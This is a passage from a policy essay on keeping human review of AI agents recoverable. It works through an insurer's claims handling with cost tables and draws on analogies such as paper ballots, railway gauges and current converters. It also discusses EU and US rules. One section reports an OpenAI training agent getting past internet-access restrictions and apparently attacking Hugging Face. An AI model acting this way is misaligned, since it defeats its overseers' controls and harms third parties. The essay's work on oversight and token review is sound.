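- Each handler spends five hours a day reviewing, on 220 days a year, and costs the insurer $70,000 a year.
- The software changes cost $165,000 with AI, as Bun did, or three salaries of $165,000 without it.

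The first readings take 25,000 hours and the questions take 10,000. At 1,100 hours per handler, the insurer needs 32 handlers, who cost $2.24 million a year. Including the software changes, the first year costs about $2.74 million if programmers make the changes by hand and $2.41 million if AI makes them. AI cuts the software bill by two-thirds, but it cuts the total by only 12% in the first year and about 3% over five years.

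The number of handlers depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Hours a year | Handlers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35,000 | 32 |
| AI summaries cut the first reading to 5 minutes | 18,333 | 17 |
| Handlers are out of practice and need 25 minutes | 51,667 | 47 |
| The number of large payments doubles | 70,000 | 64 |
| Handlers read a random fifth of large payments | 7,000 | 7 |

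AI would save the insurer far more by helping its handlers than by rewriting its software. But a handler who reads only the AI's summary may miss what it left out. Checking only a sample of the agents' work would cost even less and would show how often they make mistakes, but 80,000 large payments a year would go out without human review.

Review in the basic case costs $22.40 per large payment. If these payments average $8,000, handlers would only have to save 0.28% of the money to cover their cost. The calculation leaves out recruitment, training, managers and any business lost through slower service. Even so, a large insurer could decide on its own to pay 32 salaries. That expense would keep the insurer from returning to review only if errors were rare, there were no handlers to hire, or partners also charged penalties.

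### Depending on the tools that do the switching

A firm that uses AI to escape one dependence may acquire another. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* predicts that as AI takes over making software, new path dependencies will form and control over the means of producing software will become strategically important. It also contrasts conventional development, in which people approve requirements and designs and keep successive versions of them, with development by agents, which produce plans, notes and memories that they partly overwrite or throw away. An insurer might therefore find that the reasons for its claims rules have been lost, or exist only in an agent's memory on a vendor's platform and may be impossible to take to another vendor.

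The tools can also become unavailable. When Gergely met Sumner shortly before he published his account, US export controls had cut off access to Fable, the model used for the port. The government soon resolved the problem, but a firm halfway through a conversion would have had to wait or use another model. Vendors could also block the tools. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that platforms will use technical limits and terms of service to keep out agents that move customers' data, and that these bans will be difficult to enforce. But a lot depends on whether the law treats a customer's agent as the customer or as an unwelcome bot.

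Cheap switching also wouldn't guarantee that the review a firm gets back is any good. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor chooses both how much harm to prevent and how open its product is to inspection. Buyers require a minimum of openness, and the vendor provides exactly that, because more openness would cost money and create more evidence against it. It then prevents less harm than would be best for society. They call this *proxy compliance*.

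In their example, harm has a 60% chance if the vendor does nothing, and preventing all of it would be worthwhile. Lower switching costs reduced the chance of harm from 37% to 27%, but setting the switching cost to zero in the same equations would still leave it at about 21%. Being able to switch helps customers only if they can find out that something is wrong.

Human review could easily become compliance of this kind, since outsiders can't tell whether a handler has read a file. AI could write plausible reasons for 100,000 approvals at almost no cost. AI may therefore reduce the cost of appearing to review files by more than it reduces the cost of actually reviewing them.

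### Stopping agents and reviewing them

Two AI developers halted some of their own systems in 2026. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and within days said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

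These pauses show that a developer that controls its whole system can stop agents quickly once it knows something is wrong, but finding out can take longer. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on the AI company Hugging Face to July 11–13, but OpenAI didn't discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

A company can stop an agent if someone has the authority to do it and a way to cut the agent off. To review the agent's work, it also has to keep readable records, retain trained staff and accept slower decisions for as long as the agent is running. A laboratory can pause a training run for two weeks and accept the delay, but an insurer that receives a million claims a year would build up a backlog of about 38,000 if it switched off its agents for that long.

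OpenAI could also stop a training run without its competitors or customers changing their systems first. An insurer can give the same kind of order to its own agents, but the garages' agents would still be set up for answers within seconds. If thousands of insurers, garages and banks wanted human review back, no manager would have the authority to set a date for all of them.

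## How could human review be kept recoverable, or brought back?

American elections lost and later regained a check that people could carry out, although no national law required every county to restore it. In 2016 about a fifth of voters used machines that left no paper record of their votes, but by 2024 very few did.

### How paper ballots came back

The 2000 presidential election ended in a dispute over punch-card ballots in Florida. Congress responded in 2002 with the Help America Vote Act, which phased out punch cards and lever machines. Many states replaced them with touch-screen machines that stored votes directly in computer memory. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that studies elections, some of these machines printed a record of the voter's choices, but many did not.

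The act did require a permanent paper record that officials could audit by hand. A touch-screen machine could meet this requirement by printing its stored votes after the polls closed. But if it had stored the wrong vote, it would print the same wrong vote, so the printout was a poor check. A paper record is a useful check only if the voter can see it before she casts her ballot.

Security experts had warned about paperless voting machines for years, but most of the move away from them came after Russian cyberattacks on election infrastructure in 2016. The Brennan Center estimates that around 27.5 million people voted on paperless machines that year. PBS's *12 percent of voters use paperless machines vulnerable to hacking* reports that 14 states used them as the main polling-place equipment in at least some counties and towns. Virginia withdrew approval from its remaining paperless machines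 in September 2017, two months before it elected a governor. In 2019 a federal judge barred Georgia from using its paperless machines after that year.

The Brennan Center estimates that the share of votes with a paper record rose from 82% in 2016 to 93% in 2020, and it expected about 98% for 2024. The official 2024 figure counts election jurisdictions, not votes, so a small county counts the same as a large city. More than 98% of jurisdictions had equipment that marks a paper ballot or produces an auditable record, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025).

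Federal money helped a lot. States received over $800 million, or about $29 for each person who had voted on a paperless machine in 2016, though they didn't spend all of it on new machines. Congress never required a paper record that voters could check, and in 2019 the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, was resisting further funding. Luck also helped. Forecasters had expected up to 12% of voters to use paperless machines in 2020, but during the pandemic many people voted by mail, on paper ballots.

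Votebeat (2025) reported that only Louisiana and a handful of counties in states such as Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana still lacked a paper record in March 2025. The counties tend to be rural and short of money for new equipment.

Machines still count nearly all the ballots, because they are faster, cheaper and more accurate than people, but paper records let officials check the machines. Forty-eight states require some kind of audit after an election, and in every swing state officials count a sample of the paper records by hand and compare it with the electronic count. They can also count all the records by hand if they have to, as Georgia did for about five million presidential votes in 2020. The Brennan Center points out that this would have been impossible there two years earlier. Some states audit only after they certify the result, but an audit finished before then is human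 review in the full sense, because officials can still correct the outcome.

This problem was easier than the insurer's because a county that buys paper ballots gets the whole benefit even if the next county keeps its touch screens. A county short of money could therefore solve its problem with a grant. Most voters were also still using paper in 2016, so manufacturers still made the scanners and officials in most states still knew how to handle the ballots. If nearly every firm in an industry had dropped human review, there would be no such majority to copy from.

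### Changing together on a fixed date

Railways in the southern United States did have to change together. Puffert reports that North America had six railway gauges in widespread use by the 1870s, and that most southern lines had their rails five feet apart, a few inches wider than the northern standard. Where the two systems met, workers moved freight from one train to another or lifted the cars and changed their wheels.

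In February 1886 the southern railways agreed on a date to narrow their gauge. Their crews drove new spikes in advance and prepared the rolling stock. On May 31 and June 1, they moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was half an inch wider than the northern one, close enough for the same trains to use both.

Gross (2020), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, argues that the railways may have managed this because they were already colluding. They belonged to a cartel that set freight rates, so they met regularly and had some way to enforce agreements. On the routes Gross studied, freight moved from steamships to railways after the change, but total shipments and prices stayed the same.

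An insurers' association could set a date for returning to human review in the same way, and would face the same suspicion. An agreement to hold large payments for an hour is also an agreement about how fast to serve customers, so a competition authority might want to approve it first.

The change was also fairly cheap, since the crews only had to move one rail a short distance. Elsewhere, different gauges survived where networks had grown large before anyone saw the value of a common one. Spain still uses its own gauge on much of its network, and Puffert cites an estimate that converting it would cost $5 billion.

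### Converters that make a common date unnecessary

The cranes that lifted railway cars onto new wheels were slow gateways. Paul David and Julie Bunn studied a much better one in *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (1988).

Their case is electricity supply. Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, which they couldn't send far at a reasonable cost, while their rivals sold alternating current, which could be sent long distances. A city full of direct-current motors could not easily change suppliers. The rotary converter, which came into use in the 1890s, turned alternating current into direct current. With a converter, a utility could bring in power from a distant station, and its customers could keep their old motors until they wore out. This helped alternating current win, because moving to it no longer meant scrapping everything at once. Some buildings in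 Manhattan still received direct current in 2007.

A gateway would give the claims handler time for review without any change to the garage's system, but a gateway can also make it easier to stay without review. If a bank insists on a person's confirmation and a program supplies it automatically, the insurer can keep its low-oversight agent and still deal with the bank. Anyone who pays for a gateway should therefore ask whether it lets the design with human review or the one without it stay unchanged.

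### The best time to act is when least is known

Gateways and common dates are easier to arrange before an industry has built itself around one design, but at that stage nobody knows whether human review will be worth having. David described this problem in his 1987 essay *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age*. A government can influence the choice between technologies only briefly, near the beginning, when it knows least about them. He called such a government a "blind giant". He also warned of "angry orphans", users left with equipment that nobody supports after the other technology wins.

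In Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to win the market for the untried technology rises from about 63 at the start to about 207 after fifty adoptions. A government that pays at the start spends the 63 whether or not the technology turns out to be needed, while one that waits spends the 207 only if it is. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of needing the technology is below about 30%, leaving aside what adopters lose in the meantime.

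A third option is to spend a little early to make a later change cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government spends 10 at the start to keep the second technology usable, and this cuts the cost of a later change from 207 to 100. This would be the cheapest of the three options if the chance of needing the technology is between about 9% and 53%. That range is wide, so a government that is quite unsure whether it will need human review could still justify preserving it.

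David gave similar advice, writing that one thing public policy could do "is to try to delay the market from committing". Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, work out when this advice holds. They extend Arthur's first model by assuming that most adopters prefer one of the two standards but the government can't tell which. In their model, a government that cares only about current users should support the leading standard, because those users gain when more people join them, while one that cares only about future users should support the trailing standard by enough to halve the lead.

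In Arthur's first example, a technology locks in the market once it is more than 20 adoptions ahead. At a lead of exactly 20, the patient government would steer the next ten adopters to the trailing technology. If adopters are equally likely to prefer either technology, this raises the trailing one's chance of winning from about 2% to about 26%. If most adopters prefer the leader, it will probably win anyway, so the intervention does little harm.

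Cabral and Kretschmer also find that this patient government should wait until just before lock-in, when it has learned as much as it can. That advice is dangerous for human review, because no regulator can see how close an industry is to lock-in. Their examples show how hard it is to judge an intervention even afterwards. Europe imposed a standard for second-generation mobile phones early, and people there adopted the phones faster. The United States let several standards compete, and both rival third-generation standards were based on the one that survived there.

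### What each measure would do, and how it could fail

If technical standards included *pause points and readable records*, an industry would not have to renegotiate the messages its agents exchange in order to bring back human review. Adding the pause would take little work, since messages such as MCP's "input_required" result already exist. A standard could also require a receiving agent to treat "waiting for a person" as a delay, not a refusal.

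The record is harder to specify. A standard that required only a complete log could produce something like the voting machine's printout, which met the law but was of little use to anyone checking the vote. Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few things that would reveal a failure. In the biology laboratory they observed, a researcher checked an agent's analysis of a walking fly by plotting the positions of its left and right front legs. The legs should move in turn, so he could see within seconds that something was wrong if the two lines didn't alternate. But the same plot would look normal if the agent had placed every label one video frame too early or too late.

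A standard could therefore require a test of the record itself. Someone would plant errors in a batch of claims, and a handler who knows the work but hasn't seen the claims would get ten minutes for each. If she couldn't find most of the errors, the record would fail the test. This would cost far more than checking that a log exists, and vendors would probably press for the cheaper rule.

*Rules on compatibility* would address partners' unwillingness to wait for human review. A regulator could require garages and banks to keep offers open for an hour when the payment is above some amount. A firm with human review would then keep more of the benefit of dealing with low-oversight partners, perhaps enough for a firm to bring review back even if no others did.

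Suppose holding a repair slot costs a garage $5. For the insurer with 100,000 large payments a year, the garages' total cost would be $500,000, compared with $2.24 million for the insurer's own handlers. Making the insurer pay the $5 would discourage it from requesting a hold unless someone was going to read the file. If the rule fails, it will probably be because garages obey it but favor fast customers in other ways, such as by giving them better slots.

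*Purchasing rules* rely on a large buyer, often a government. In the 1970s the US Air Force ordered about sixty tanker and cargo aircraft based on the DC-10 airliner. Cabral and Kretschmer report that the order kept the DC-10 in production longer, although the Boeing 747 had seemed the obvious choice. A public insurer or health service that bought only agents with working human review could likewise keep vendors developing such agents. The buyer would pay more and wait longer for decisions, and it might be wrong about which features matter.

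In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor is only as open to inspection as buyers require, so the minimum buyers set matters a lot. In their example, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 without changing the high switching cost would cut the chance of harm from 37% to about 19%. Independent audits do even better in the model, but Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they audit may both be content with an audit that only looks rigorous.

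Passi and Singh list terms that a buyer could put in the contract: access to the logs of any incident, the right to an independent assessment, and clear duties to retain and disclose data. These terms are easy to get while an insurer is still choosing between vendors, but may be impossible to get once it depends on one. The buyer should also decide internally who may stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or order it to redo a job.

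*A common switching date* addresses firms' fear of switching alone. The direct burdens are a short, busy period of conversion and any compensation the industry pays to owners of systems that the change makes useless. As in the worked model, even modest doubt that the others will switch is enough to make a firm wait, and a regulator that has already changed the date once will raise such doubt.

*Regular practice for reviewers* keeps people available who can tell a good repair bill from a bad one, and a small programme takes little staff time. If 1% of an insurer's large payments are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment, however many payments the insurer makes. At the times assumed earlier, reviewing 300 files takes about 105 hours, or a tenth of one handler's year. The insurer would learn something about its agents from a sample that size,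 but reviewing it wouldn't keep a team in practice or train anyone new.

Training is more expensive. If a trainee costs $70,000 a year for three years, replacing the 40 reviewers who retire each year from the imaginary industry of 1,000 costs $8.4 million a year. No insurer wants to pay to train handlers whom its rivals will hire, but a levy on all insurers would share the cost. The levy could still fail if trainees spent the three years approving files without being expected to read them.

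The order of these measures matters because each can make the next one easier. In the worked model, firms that return to review together must make up more than 5/12 of the industry when partners' systems are incompatible, but only more than 1/12 when firms keep four-fifths of the benefit. A government agency that accounts for a tenth of an industry's business could therefore tip the industry back to review if a compatibility rule were already in place. Without the rule, the agency would probably just pay more for its own purchases.

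### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act already deals with part of this problem. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risk and autonomy.

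Article 14 mostly requires that human oversight be possible. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, but for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other articles require high-risk systems to keep logs, and require the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

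The duty would have applied from August 2026 to systems that the act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

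That is a reasonable ground for waiting, and it fits David's point about acting with too little information. But firms will keep buying agents in the meantime. The act largely exempts private companies' high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives firms more time to install systems that may never have to comply with the duty.

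The act also leaves out many relevant uses of AI. It counts AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but it doesn't list AI that settles car claims. A driver whose claim an agent refused might instead rely on EU data-protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions with serious effects. That right helps one person at a time, after the decision, and doesn't help an insurer whose garages won't wait for human review.

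The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 14. Its main work on agent standards is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose standards are mostly voluntary. In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and security research for agents. NIST also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, control what they may do and track their actions.

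This work could help human review, though it is more about security and interoperability. A claims handler can't judge an agent's payment if she can't find out which agent made it or on whose authority. NIST could also raise reviewers' needs in discussions where most participants build or run agents, as with MCP. Companies could ignore the result unless government buyers wrote it into their contracts.

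### The danger of a ritual

There is a serious case against requiring human review at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they override it when it is right. The policies also make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the official assigned to oversee them.

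Paid testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard and colleagues (2020) found that voters also reported few errors. They ran a mock election in which machines printed one wrong choice on each ballot. Without special prompting, 40% of the voters looked over the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Passi and Singh describe people in this position as "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures that others built into the system.

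A firm under such a rule has a strong reason to comply only in form. If the law made the insurer approve all 100,000 large payments, reading them properly would take 32 handlers and cost $2.24 million a year, while approving each one in a minute would take two handlers and cost $140,000. The signatures would be the same either way. Vendors would then build screens for quick approval, and regulators would count approvals because they are easy to count. This token review could itself become entrenched, and a company that proposed a better check might find that it didn't count towards compliance.

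Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that there is evidence for the proposed form of oversight. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. His argument is therefore much stronger against rules that merely require human oversight than against tested forms of human review.

It also allows rules that preserve the ability to review without requiring approval of every action. Election officials, for example, keep every ballot without counting them all by hand. Passi and Singh criticize nominal oversight but accept that agents lose much of their value if people have to review everything they do. An insurer could let most payments go through without approval, keep records that a handler can read, and have enough trained people to check a sample and step in when they find problems.

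The insurer would have to rehearse bringing back human review, much as a hospital tests its emergency generator. Seven handlers can read a fifth of its large payments, so it could divide the country into five regions and hold every large payment in one region for review, moving to another region every few weeks. This would give the handlers practice and show whether the garages and banks in each region could still cope with a wait. A random sample from the whole country would give a better estimate of how often the agents make mistakes, since garages might take more care when they knew their region was under review. The insurer could divide its handlers between the two methods.

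Planted errors would show whether the handlers were reading the files. Suppose the insurer adds 200 inflated bills a year and cancels any payments that result. If the handlers catch 150, a regulator has some evidence that review works there. If they catch 20, the regulator should stop treating their approval as a safeguard until the insurer has changed how they work.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. It protects the industry's ability to return to review, but it does little for a customer outside the sample whose claim an agent wrongly refuses today. Also, seven handlers can't do the work of 32, so if the agents suddenly became unreliable, the insurer could immediately review only the largest payments. The rest would have to wait for new staff or go out unreviewed.
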